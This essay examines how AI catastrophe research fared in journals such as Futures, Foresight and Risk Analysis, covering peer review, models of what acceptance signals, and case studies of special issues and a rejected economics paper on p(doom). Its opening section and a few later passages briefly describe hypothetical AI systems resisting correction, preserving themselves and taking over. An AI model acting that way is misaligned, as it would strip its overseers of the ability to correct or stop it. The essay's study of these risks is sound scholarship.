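# Publishing AI catastrophe research in futures, risk and policy journals: credibility gained and costs

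## The journals, the authors and the audiences

AI catastrophe research is scholarly work on whether and how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a global disaster. It became an academic subject in the early 2000s, within a wider field that also studies nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and extreme climate change. Writers in that field use "global catastrophic risk" for the risk of a global disaster and "existential risk" for the subset of cases that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They published much of their work on AI in journals of futures studies, risk analysis and public policy ("policy journals" for short). Technical alignment research, which develops methods for making AI systems pursue intended goals, mostly appeared at machine learning conferences, on the preprint server arXiv and on internet forums.

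Companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, and nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. People who worry about catastrophe argue that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist correction, because those things help with almost any goal. If it also planned and persuaded better than people do, its makers might be unable to stop it. Other versions of the argument do not depend on a system having the wrong goal. People could use AI to make weapons, or competition could push firms and states to hand over decisions to systems that nobody has properly checked. Critics dispute nearly every step, especially whether real systems would pursue goals in this way and how much anyone can usefully say about systems that do not exist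 yet.

### Five journals

*Futures*, founded in 1968 and now owned by Elsevier, is the oldest of the journals that matter most here. Futures researchers mostly describe several possible futures and ask how people might bring about the better ones, rather than make forecasts. In March 2026 Derbyshire, Beard and three colleagues on the editorial team published *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*. They ask authors who submit mathematical models to state their assumptions openly, to say whose preferred future a model serves, and to consider how publishing it might change the behaviour it describes. They prefer relevance to precision and call accuracy "a dubious concept" in a field that offers alternative views of the future. They also want authors to engage with the journal's earlier debates instead of using it as an outlet for one more model. The article is not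 mainly about AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how *Futures* treats AI papers. Still, a referee with these priorities would press an author hard on hidden assumptions and perhaps less hard on whether a claim about neural networks is correct.

*Foresight*, a bimonthly journal published by Emerald, is for futurists and foresight practitioners, who help organisations think about the long term. Ozcan Saritas of the University of Manchester edits it. Authors choose a category for their paper, and two of the categories leave plenty of room for speculation. A "viewpoint" rests on the author's opinion, while a "conceptual paper" develops hypotheses and is usually discursive. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, a very speculative paper that fourteen authors published in the journal, won a 2020 award for outstanding paper. It considers what might become of civilization over millions,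 billions or trillions of years.

*Risk Analysis* is more practical. It has traditionally focused on risks to public health, safety and the environment, and its editors especially want real-world applications in which analysis demonstrably improves risk management. The Society for Risk Analysis sends the journal to all its members and describes its readers as researchers and practitioners from eight groups of sciences, including behavioural and engineering sciences but not computer science. The journal's *Editorial Staff* page lists Louis Anthony (Tony) Cox, a risk consultant who also holds a post at the University of Colorado, as editor-in-chief.

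Research on a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to place in such a journal, but Risk Analysis' *Author Guidelines* provide for "Perspectives" of up to about 3,500 words, which need not be empirical and may offer a new interpretation of existing data or theory. The journal has also published full research articles on the subject. In 2025 it ran a paper on AI takeover in a special issue, alongside studies of maritime accidents and tunnel projects. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues explain in their introduction, *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, that the paper compares the capabilities a takeover would require with those of current large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

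*Global Policy*, at Durham University, has the most openly political ambitions of the five. Its *Editorial Statement & Background* lists globally relevant risks and collective action problems first among the journal's subjects, and the editors hope to "inform and engage senior policymakers" as well as companies and international bodies. In their *Editorial Statement* (2014), they planned to do this through research articles of 8,000 words, shorter surveys of the state of knowledge, and commentaries of 1,500 words by policymakers. David Held and Patrick Dunleavy were then the general editors. The sample topics for surveys included nanotechnology, outer space and Antarctica but not AI, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published on existential risk in the journal the year before.

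Karamjit Gill edits the Springer journal *AI & Society*. He and his fellow editors look for contributors in the humanities, social sciences, design and digital media arts, and for work on values "beyond algorithmic optimization, efficiency, or profitability". The journal's Open Forum category is for ideas and research in progress. In the 2024 call for the journal's *Special issue on AI and Democracy*, the organisers said that Open Forum papers should reach reporters and general readers as well as academics, and that two reviewers would read every contribution.

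### From submission to decision

In peer review, independent specialists assess a manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. Emerald's account of the procedure at Foresight is a fair guide to how journals of this kind work. The author uploads a manuscript with all names removed. The editor reads it and may reject it without consulting anyone (a "desk rejection"), usually because it does not fit the journal or because the writing or general quality is too low. Otherwise, the editor sends it to at least two referees. The author and referees do not learn each other's identities. After the referees comment, the editor accepts the paper, asks for minor or major revisions, or rejects it. The same referees often read the revised paper, but the editor makes the final decision.

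Emerald aims for a first decision within 60 days. Between June 2023 and May 2024 the average was 102 days, and *Foresight* accepted 18% of submissions. The journal is selective, but its acceptance rate covers every subject and combines desk rejections with rejections by referees. The rate therefore mostly measures competition for space and doesn't show how closely anyone checked the accepted papers.

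How well a paper about AI is reviewed depends heavily on which referees the editor chooses. Technical review means refereeing by people who can check a paper's claims about how AI systems work, or its mathematics. *Foresight*'s policy is to match the reviewer's expertise to the manuscript, but a typical paper on AI catastrophe combines some risk analysis, some philosophy, a view of how future machines will behave, and a policy proposal. An editor could send it to two experienced foresight scholars and comply with the policy without getting any technical review.

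Peer review differs somewhat between the journals. At *Risk Analysis*, an area editor handles the manuscript and makes a decision based on the reviews. According to its 2014 statement, *Global Policy* drew referees from its own editorial board. *AI & Society* lets authors propose reviewers and asks for those reviewers' names and affiliations. Authors could propose a specialist the editor doesn't know about, but they could also propose a friend.

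Dubai Future Foundation's *Editing the Future* (2026) records a meeting of seven editors of futures journals, including Saritas and Patrick van der Duin of *Futures*, at which the shrinking supply of referees came up as one of the main changes of recent decades. It also describes the field as "deluged by junk scholarship". These are editors' impressions of futures studies in general, unsupported by counts, but they make it plausible that willing referees who also understand machine learning are hard to find.

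Journals can also publish material under their names without sending it to referees. Global Policy runs columns and essays on its website under editorial oversight, and the columns usually appear within two weeks. Only research articles in the journal go through double-blind review. A citation that lists only "Global Policy" as the source could refer to a website piece or a research article.

Machine learning researchers, by contrast, publish mainly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where an accepted paper counts for as much as a journal article does in other fields. Everyone submits by the same deadline. Several reviewers, mostly other machine learning researchers and often doctoral students, read each paper over a few weeks, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. Reviewers expect experiments or proofs, so even a good essay on what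 machines might do in thirty years would struggle to be accepted. The process has well-known faults, including hurried reviews and a good deal of luck, but the reviewers themselves work on machine learning systems.

Nobody referees arXiv papers before they appear. Moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarship, and it is usually online within days. On forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the early discussion of alignment took place, authors post first and critics respond in public comments. Some of that criticism is more expert and detailed than anything a journal could arrange, but some posts get none. The referees' reports at the five policy journals, by contrast, normally stay private.

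### Who took the work there

The usual starting point is Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted such outcomes into four classes, from sudden extinction ("bangs") to a slow loss of what makes the future valuable ("whimpers"), and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal that began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists favour using technology to move beyond human biological limits, so the paper's first readers were already inclined to take superintelligence seriously, and few officials or risk analysts would have come across it.

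Three research institutes then brought the subject into more conventional settings. Bostrom directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, in 2011. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012.

Researchers on catastrophic risk wrote a good deal about why the subject deserved study but little about why they chose particular journals. Nick Bostrom complained in 2013 that scholars were neglecting it, noting that Scopus, a database of academic literature, held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 that matched a search for "human extinction". Someone who sees the problem that way has an obvious reason to publish in journals that Scopus indexes, though Bostrom was arguing for more research,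 not for any one outlet.

The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Baum in the same year and published its notes as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). He attributed the Oxford institute's influence to its free online work, its answers to the press and its involvement in policy. He said the Cambridge centre's founders were using their own influence and the university's "brand" to bring important people together. He did not mention journals in either explanation. Baum also thought there was a reasonable chance of persuading DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded a great deal of AI research, to build safety into its robotics programmes. However, AI risk was speculative, and he thought the Pentagon might prefer more tangible goals. He expected preparations for catastrophe to win political support more easily if they also helped against hurricanes and droughts.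 He therefore had good reason to want AI risk covered in the same journals as those hazards, though he did not give that as his reason.

The institute's choice of journals was more mixed than the label "policy journals" suggests. GCRI's *Publications* lists three articles and a short comment on AI in *AI & Society* between 2017 and 2023, and another four articles in *Information*, a broad open-access journal. The institute's articles in *Futures*, where Baum co-edited a special issue on catastrophic threats in 2015, dealt with refuges, nuclear winter, nanotechnology and climate change. The list includes nothing in *Global Policy*. Barrett and Baum's model of how a self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe, one of the institute's more formal pieces of AI work, appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, a journal for AI researchers, so the institute had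 not given up on that audience.

The Cambridge centre's link to *Futures* became closer. In 2020 the journal published a paper by SJ Beard of the centre and colleagues on how to put probabilities on existential catastrophe, along with a reply by Baum. By 2026 Beard was on the journal's editorial team. Academic fields normally grow this way, since editors recruit regular contributors, but it also gave the field some influence over how a journal that published its work was run.

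### Four audiences, two charges

These authors wanted legitimacy, meaning a given audience's acceptance that a claim deserves a serious hearing. Legitimacy is distinct from truth, since people have taken many theories seriously for a long time that turned out to be false, and ignored some that turned out to be true. It also varies by audience, and these authors were addressing four.

Other academics decide on posts, grants and journal space, and most of them normally expect a refereed article first. Officials need something they can cite to a minister or a committee, and they rarely have time to judge the argument themselves, so they may rely heavily on the standing of the source. Members of the public seldom read journals and would mostly learn of the research through reporters. Technical alignment researchers are the hardest of the four audiences to reach through these journals, because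 they have their own outlets and can check claims about AI for themselves, so a journal's approval matters less to them. In *Publications*, for example, Baum sums up one of his 2017 articles as being about how to motivate AI researchers to choose socially beneficial designs, but it appeared in *AI & Society*, whose editors were looking mainly to the humanities, social sciences and arts.

Critics make two independent charges against publishing AI catastrophe research in policy journals. The first is that the journals accepted speculative papers about advanced AI with little technical review, so publication gave the arguments credibility they didn't deserve. The second is that technical alignment researchers rarely cite these papers, which would mean that the authors reached some audiences while cutting themselves off from the people who work on AI itself. Refereeing records and close reading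 of the papers can help assess the first charge. Citations can help assess the second, though imperfectly, because a researcher can absorb an argument from a book or a forum post and never cite the article where it first appeared.

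## Theory: what acceptance by a journal can tell a reader

A reader who cannot check a paper's argument can still learn something from its acceptance, provided the journal accepts good papers more often than bad ones. How much the reader learns depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. Nobody has measured these rates for the policy journals, so the rates in the examples here are invented.

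### What one acceptance is worth

Suppose a journal accepts 30% of the sound papers it receives and 10% of the unsound ones. If it receives 100 of each, it publishes 30 sound papers and 10 unsound ones, so the odds that a paper is sound rise from 1:1 at submission to 3:1 at publication. Acceptance multiplies the odds by 3 (30% divided by 10%) whatever they were at the start. If only one submission in five is sound, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and a published paper is still more likely to be unsound.

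Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another journal. Say there are eight such journals, each decides independently, and the author keeps submitting until one accepts. The chance that all eight reject a sound paper is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so 94% of sound papers get published somewhere. For unsound papers the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so 57% get published, and the factor falls to about 1.65.

| Journals the author will try | Sound papers published | Unsound papers published | Publication multiplies the odds by |
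|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 2.68 |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 2.21 |
| 8 | 94% | 57% | 1.65 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 81% | 1.22 |

The signal weakens in this example because readers see the acceptance and none of the rejections, not because any journal has lowered its standards. A reader who knew the history would still give a paper accepted at the first attempt the full factor of 3. For a paper accepted after seven rejections, the factor would be about 0.5, which is below the factor of 1 for a paper whose reception is unknown. Authors seldom disclose their rejections, though the economist Jakub Growiec has done so.

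Real journals do not decide independently. If referees at different journals notice the same faults, an unsound paper gains little from a second or third try, and the factor stays closer to 3. Authors may also correct mistakes between attempts, so the published version can be better than the first submission.

Persistence costs time as well. With these rates and a limit of eight journals, a sound paper needs about three submissions on average and an unsound one nearly six. At *Foresight*'s recent average of 102 days to a first decision, that is roughly 320 days against 580. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, showed mathematically how such costs can keep weak papers away from good journals. In their model, an author decides whether to try a high-ranking journal or settle for a low-ranking one. Let G be the extra value of the better publication,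 C the cost of trying for it, p the chance that the better journal accepts a strong paper and q the chance that it accepts a weak one. Authors send it only their strong papers when

p × G > C > q × G.

If G is 10 points and the chances are 30% and 10%, any cost between 1 and 3 points makes it worthwhile to send strong papers, but not weak ones, to the better journal. When submission and resubmission have no cost, everyone sends everything to the better journal, unless journals limit how often an author may submit a paper. A cost for resubmitting rejected papers can be enough by itself, because weak papers incur it more often. Slow reviews and fussy formatting rules, which academics hate, may therefore help by discouraging weak submissions.

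The model assumes that authors know how good their papers are. This is reasonable for an author who has hidden an inconvenient result, but less so for one with a mistaken theory of how future machines will behave. That author may believe the theory and be as willing to go through journal review as an author who is right.

### When no referee can check the technical claims

If p and q are equal, no cost can separate strong papers from weak ones, and Tiokhin and colleagues conclude that honest submission cannot exist. For claims about AI systems, p and q would be equal at policy journals if none of their referees could assess such claims. If a journal accepts 20% of papers with correct technical claims and 20% of papers with incorrect ones, the factor is exactly 1, so acceptance doesn't change the odds that a paper's technical claims are correct.

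The same journal might review other things well. Suppose half of its submissions make a sound policy argument and half, independently, make sound technical claims about AI. The referees can judge only the policy argument, and they accept 30% of papers where it is sound and 10% where it isn't. Among the published papers, 75% have a sound policy argument but only 50% have sound technical claims, and 37.5% have both. A reader who assumed that the referees had checked both equally well would expect 56% to have both, and this overestimate is the undeserved credibility that critics of the policy journals complain about.

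Editors will find a technical referee for some papers. If they do so for one paper in four, and acceptance rates are 30% and 10% for those papers and 20% for all the rest, the factor for technical claims is about 1.3. Readers cannot tell which papers were properly checked, because referees' reports stay private. Acceptance may also be weak indirect evidence that a paper's technical claims are sound, since authors who are careful about policy are probably more careful than average about machine learning. Some papers barely depend on technical claims. For example, a proposal for an international inspection agency could be useful even if its author were vague about how neural networks learn.

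### Thorstad's case for peer review

In June 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad argued that effective altruists should submit much more of their work to peer review. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its donors have funded a good deal of research on AI catastrophe, and many of its central texts appeared on blogs and forums.

Thorstad describes academic review as a set of safeguards. An independent publisher with a scholarly reputation has each manuscript reviewed before publication. At least two leading specialists in the paper's subject, typically with a doctorate and relevant publications, write reports, and anonymity lets them be blunt. Review can take several rounds, after which the editor can still reject the paper. On a forum, by contrast, anyone can comment, but only after publication, and commenters cannot block or change the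 text. Thorstad is almost as critical of the reviews that foundations commission for their own reports. Authors often know who the reviewers are, the reviewers may want to stay on good terms with the foundation, and he had never heard of a bad review causing Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this area, to scrap a report.

The policy journals have most of these safeguards, but they may lack specialist reviewers for papers that are partly about machine learning. The large AI conferences have a different weakness by Thorstad's standards, since many of their reviewers are still doctoral students. He compares journals with blogs, so his comparison supports refereeing in general and gives no reason to prefer *Futures* to NeurIPS.

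He gives two independent reasons for caring about peer review. It sorts and improves manuscripts, and scholars ignore work that has not been through it. To support the first, he cites a survey by Mark Ware in which 93% of researchers rejected the idea that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their own last paper. He also cites two studies that compare reviewers' opinions with later results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2008. After they allowed for the applicant's field, track record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed papers submitted to four top economics journals and found that those with stronger recommendations from referees later received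 more citations.

The NIH result is much weaker near the funding cutoff. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, where most funding decisions fall. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would put them in the right order 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) tentatively attributes even reviewers' success with the top 2% to the Matthew effect, the tendency of eminent scientists to collect further credit because they are already eminent.

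These correlations may also understate how well reviewers judge proposals. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, noted that the NIH funds few applications with poor scores and does not choose them at random. It also negotiates with applicants over the problems reviewers found, so the funded project may be better than the proposal they scored.

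Little of this applies to a futures journal judging a paper on AI takeover. Li and Agha found no sign that reviewers helped screen out work that few people would cite, beyond what applicants' records already showed. Their sample contained only funded grants, which excluded the worst proposals, and Fang and colleagues take it as generally agreed that reviewers can spot seriously flawed applications. But those reviewers were biomedical scientists reading biomedical proposals, and the referees in the economics study also belonged to the profession that later did much of the citing. A futures scholar could predict very well which papers other futures scholars will cite and still miss a false claim about neural networks.

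Thorstad claims that scholars ignore unreviewed work. He cites no survey, but says that almost any faculty member at a leading university would confirm it, and he quotes a critique that rated most of the public research by the AI safety company Conjecture below the standard of a workshop paper. His claim is plausible for academics in general, but much less so for machine learning researchers, who read unrefereed papers on arXiv all the time.

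### Currie's worry about cautious science

The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), was more worried about good ideas that scientific institutions discourage. He wrote the paper while working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Beard and Hobson (2024) say in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that it profoundly influenced the centre's approach to research.

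Currie describes research as a search through possible answers. In a "cold" search, researchers work methodically through answers close to what they already believe. In a "hot" search, they jump to distant ones. Most people who see the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 guess that 9 comes next, which is a cold search, although other continuations are possible. Currie defines a community's creativity by how likely its members are to explore a wide range of answers. Even cautious members can do this as a group if they start from very different assumptions.

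Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs, grants and publication, so they learn to choose questions their peers already respect. Funders want to know in advance what a project will achieve. Permanent posts are scarce (only three or four in every hundred British PhD students could expect one at a university), which discourages projects that are unlikely to succeed. A scientist can lose standing by giving a disreputable idea a fair hearing. Currie also observes that leading journals prefer work central to their own discipline, so interdisciplinary work ends up in less well-regarded ones. That could explain how some AI catastrophe research reached the policy journals without anyone seeking lenient referees.

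Currie thinks cold searches suit existential risk badly. Catastrophes that have never happened leave no record for building a statistical model. They also involve several complicated systems at once, and researchers may not know which dangers to consider. Currie compares the subject with palaeontology, where scientists with very little evidence make progress by speculating and then testing what their speculations imply. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because palaeontologists can hope to find more fossils, while some claims about superintelligent machines may stay untestable until such machines exist.

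Experimental evidence supports part of the worry. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 grant proposals to 142 faculty reviewers at a leading medical research university. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. This penalty is modest and would probably decide the outcome only for proposals near the cut-off. But the experiment was in medicine, and reviewers in the early 2000s might have penalized an idea as strange as AI takeover more heavily.

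If referees do penalise novelty, a rejection is weaker evidence against an unusual paper than against a conventional one. Editors can respond by being more open, but acceptance then becomes weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose a cautious journal accepts 10% of sound papers and 1% of unsound ones, while an open journal accepts 60% and 30%. Given the same submissions, the open journal publishes six times as many sound papers, but its acceptance only doubles the odds that a paper is sound, while the cautious journal's multiplies them by 10. A government adviser looking for something reliable to cite should prefer the cautious journal, while a researcher looking for ideas may prefer the open one.

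Currie would keep peer review. He calls his list of causes speculative, says that people often need cautious science, and mentions with some approval *PLOS ONE*, a journal that publishes any result its reviewers judge methodologically sound. A referee on that model can let a wild hypothesis through and still check the mathematics. His argument therefore gives editors a reason to tolerate strange conclusions, but hardly a reason to drop technical referees.

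### One paper, two reputations

Scientists also argue about who counts as a scientist. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave the name "boundary-work" to the way scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from its rivals. They choose the description to suit the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more money and teaching posts for science, had to compete with both the Church and the engineers. He presented science as practical and based on observation when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Science is all of these things, so Gieryn does not accuse him of lying.

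Boundary-work can also exclude people from science. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The public regarded him as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820, but the city's anatomists rejected him. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts were prejudiced and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, which strengthened the anatomists' case that he was appealing to people who could not judge. The university refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Even so, some phrenological ideas later passed into accepted science.

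The public could respect AI catastrophe researchers while the machine learning profession regards them as outsiders. Phrenologists were in a similar position, although AI catastrophe research is not phrenology. An official who compares an article in *Risk Analysis* with an anonymous forum post will reasonably think better of the article, but a machine learning researcher may wonder why its authors didn't submit it to a machine learning conference.

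The same arithmetic can include that suspicion. Suppose authors send 10% of their technically strong papers to policy journals and 30% of their weak ones. A researcher who knows this should divide the odds that a paper is strong by 3 when it appears in a policy journal. If acceptance after up to eight attempts multiplies those odds by only 1.65, the combined effect is to cut them to a little over half. An official who doesn't know where strong papers usually go would apply only the 1.65. Publication would then raise the paper's standing with the official and lower it with the researcher, though both reasoned sensibly from what they knew. The researcher's inference is unfair, however, to a paper that had no chance at a machine learning conference because it contained no experiments or proofs.

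### What each theory predicts

If the policy journals did little technical review, the surviving referee reports should contain questions about framing, earlier literature and policy relevance, but none about claims about AI systems. The published articles should contain technical mistakes about as often as comparable preprints, though they may be better organised and referenced. A reader could also infer less from acceptance if a paper was rejected many times and then accepted with few changes, even if every journal involved was fairly strict.

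If Thorstad is right, refereed papers should be better than unrefereed ones on the same question, and academics and officials should use them more. Finding that government documents cite think-tank reports and forum essays as often as refereed papers would be evidence against the second prediction.

If Currie is right, referees would complain that papers are too speculative or belong elsewhere more often than they would point to errors. Several journals would reject an unusual paper before an interdisciplinary one accepted it, and the unusual papers would be no worse than the conventional ones published alongside them. Quick acceptances with cursory referee reports would fit better with the charge that review is lax. Both accounts could be right about different journals, if disciplinary journals rejected papers for being strange and the journal that finally accepted them reviewed them too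 leniently.

If boundary-work explains why technical alignment researchers rarely cite the policy journals, we would expect them to cite strong papers there about as rarely as weak ones, and to cite the same authors more when their work appears on arXiv or at a conference. We would also expect officials, who draw the boundary in a different place, to cite refereed articles that technical researchers ignore. If technical researchers instead cite the strong papers and pass over the rest, quality is the better explanation.

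## How papers were accepted, refereed and rejected

Referees' reports usually stay private, so most of what outsiders know about how journals review AI catastrophe research comes from editors' introductions, the dates printed on papers, and accounts by authors annoyed at being rejected.

### Special issues and their editors

A special issue collects papers on one theme, usually under guest editors who know the subject and many of the people working on it. If friends were approving one another's papers, one would expect to find it there.

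In a newsletter, Baum (2014) called for papers for a special issue of *Futures* on how to confront catastrophic threats. He would edit it with Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee, who had co-edited the journal's 2009 issue on human extinction. He asked authors to contact either editor with ideas and welcomed people with no background in futures studies. Papers were due on 1 September 2014, and the issue came out a year later. In *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) wrote that they had judged submissions that fitted the theme "strictly on intellectual merit" and had not tried to select particular authors or topics.

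*Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* lists ten papers besides the introduction. Baum wrote or co-wrote three of them. His co-authors on one, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, each had another paper in the issue, so half the papers came from Baum or these two co-authors. Guest editors often publish in their own issues, and journals normally have someone else handle those papers. Baum and Tonn did not mention who handled Baum's papers or who refereed any of the ten.

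Only two of the papers were mainly about AI, and both were short. Milan Ćirković argued that preventing an AI catastrophe may require a world government, that such a government could also stop AIs from simulating humanity, and that we are therefore less likely to be living in a simulation. Miles Brundage, reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, broadly accepted that advanced AI is a major threat but complained that Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down. Neither paper depends much on how real AI systems work. A philosopher could have refereed Ćirković's argument, so this issue of *Futures* shows little about whether the journal did technical review.

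The 2018 special issue was closer to one institution's project. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced it as "our special issue", and many of the papers began as talks at a Cambridge conference the centre organised in 2016. Adrian Currie edited the collection and wrote the introduction with his colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Of the fourteen other papers, Currie wrote one and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote another with five colleagues from the centre. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the conference and several of the papers.

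In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked the referees for "constructive and useful feedback" without naming them, as is normal. They also thanked Ted Fuller, then editor-in-chief of *Futures*, for guidance throughout, so at least one editor from outside the centre was involved. The dates on the centre's own paper, Avin, Wintle and colleagues' *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, suggest that its review was more than a formality. *Futures* received the paper on 26 May 2017, got a revised version eight months later and accepted it after another 17 days. Authors seldom spend months revising a paper that referees approved with little comment, though the dates don't show what the referees asked for or how long they took to reply.

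None of the 2018 papers was mainly about AI catastrophe. Their subjects included volcanoes, geoengineering, ecosystems, chemical weapons and the workings of government. Christine Aicardi and colleagues came closest, in a paper on the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme. They called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and thought it distracted people from problems with existing systems. The Cambridge editors still included the paper, so they evidently didn't insist that contributors agree with them.

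*Foresight* published a similar collection in 2019. In *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, Häggström (2019) traced the collection's ten papers to daily seminars at a research programme that he and Anders Sandberg had run in Gothenburg in autumn 2017. He mentioned "a long editorial process" but gave no details. According to CSER's list of contents, Häggström edited the issue with Catherine Rhodes, and he and Sandberg were two of the fourteen people who wrote *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, which won *Foresight*'s award.

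That paper's co-authors in effect reviewed it before any referee did. Baum, its lead author, later explained that he had needed a text all fourteen authors could support, so he held back his more controversial claims. He suspected that the field's emphasis on extinction was wrong, but the paper concluded only that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than very large disasters with survivors. Thirteen co-authors who disagree can be as demanding as two referees, but these thirteen all already thought the subject worth studying.

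These issues show close ties between editors and authors, but they don't establish that insiders reviewed the papers, because nobody outside the journals knows who the referees were. In such a small field, some of them probably came from the same circle. That could have made the reviews more lenient, but also better informed about AI. A colleague who had argued about superintelligence for years would notice gaps that an independent foresight scholar might miss. An editor who wants both independence and expertise has to find a machine learning researcher who has no connection to the authors and is willing to engage with their subject.

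### The economics of doom

In November 2025 the Polish economist Jakub Growiec posted *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* on the forum LessWrong. He reported that seven journals had desk-rejected a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner, and that an eighth had rejected it after sending it to two referees.

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, usually human extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner who acts for all of humanity and must decide how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster economic growth from "transformative AI", meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated.

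*Futures* told the authors that their results were of potential interest but that the topic fell "outside of the scope of this journal". This reason is odd, because the journal had published three special issues on catastrophe, and Baum and Tonn had ended their 2015 introduction by saying that it would welcome more papers on existential threats. The editors may have objected more to the paper's form than to its topic, since it is a mathematical model from economics. A few months later, members of the journal's editorial team published guidelines for modelling papers that discouraged authors from using *Futures* as an outlet for one more model. Growiec suspected that the idea of extinction frightened editors, and that they saw nothing to gain from publishing a prediction that would leave no readers if it came true. The rejection was a form letter, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

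The referees gave fuller reasons, though one of them wrote only four sentences. Both objected to the probabilities. The first called them "highly subjective" and without empirical support, and the second also wanted more facts. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct after losing control of a superhuman AI, and that the argument works even if the probabilities are very small.

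Growiec was right that the referees had asked for impossible data, but the paper's conclusion depends on other assumptions. If additional wealth can go on improving people's lives without limit, the expected benefits of AI can outweigh the loss from extinction, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety. The case for spending more on alignment research also assumes that the research would reduce the risk. A good economics referee could have questioned either assumption, but neither comes up in the objections Growiec quoted.

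The first referee also found the definitions of alignment and "correctability" "overly abstract", with no practical technical or institutional steps attached. Growiec replied that there were no such steps because nobody has solved alignment. That reply addresses the demand for practical steps but not the complaint about abstraction. The paper defines alignment as an AI's goals being compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind, and two people could accept this definition and still disagree about whether a given system was aligned.

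Growiec pointed out that the authors had actually written "corrigibility", a standard term in technical alignment research for a system not resisting when people correct it or switch it off. The slip is small, but a specialist would be unlikely to make it.

The closest thing to a technical objection was that Growiec and Prettner had been "overly absolute" in assuming that an AI takeover could never be reversed. The objection was reasonable, because an AI that had taken control might depend on people for some time to run power stations and chip factories, which would give them a chance to take control back. Growiec joked that he must have forgotten about John Connor and Ethan Hunt, the heroes of the *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible* films. In their April 2026 version, Growiec and Prettner address the objection in a single sentence, saying they expect a takeover to be irreversible because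 AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

These reviewers were strict enough to reject a speculative paper, which counts against the idea that such journals publish anything about superintelligence. But the objections Growiec quoted were not technical, and none addressed whether machines trained by current methods would behave as the paper predicts. The editors and referees behaved much as you would expect from Currie's account of cautious science.

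The paper was eventually published. In *AI Doom*, Growiec lists it as an open-access article in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026), which makes this at least the ninth journal to receive it. Acceptance is normally weaker evidence of a paper's quality after repeated submissions, but the difference should be small here because seven of the eight rejections came from editors who had not asked a referee about the paper's quality.

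The April 2026 version thanks two anonymous reviewers, the editor Angus Chu and several economists. A footnote claims a "consensus" that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, will not work for transformative AI. It cites only Leopold Aschenbrenner and Evan Hubinger, both of whom have written at length about the dangers of advanced AI. They may well be right about the method, but their agreement does not show a consensus. The claim evidently remained after review at a respectable economics journal, though a referee from machine learning would probably have asked for more support.

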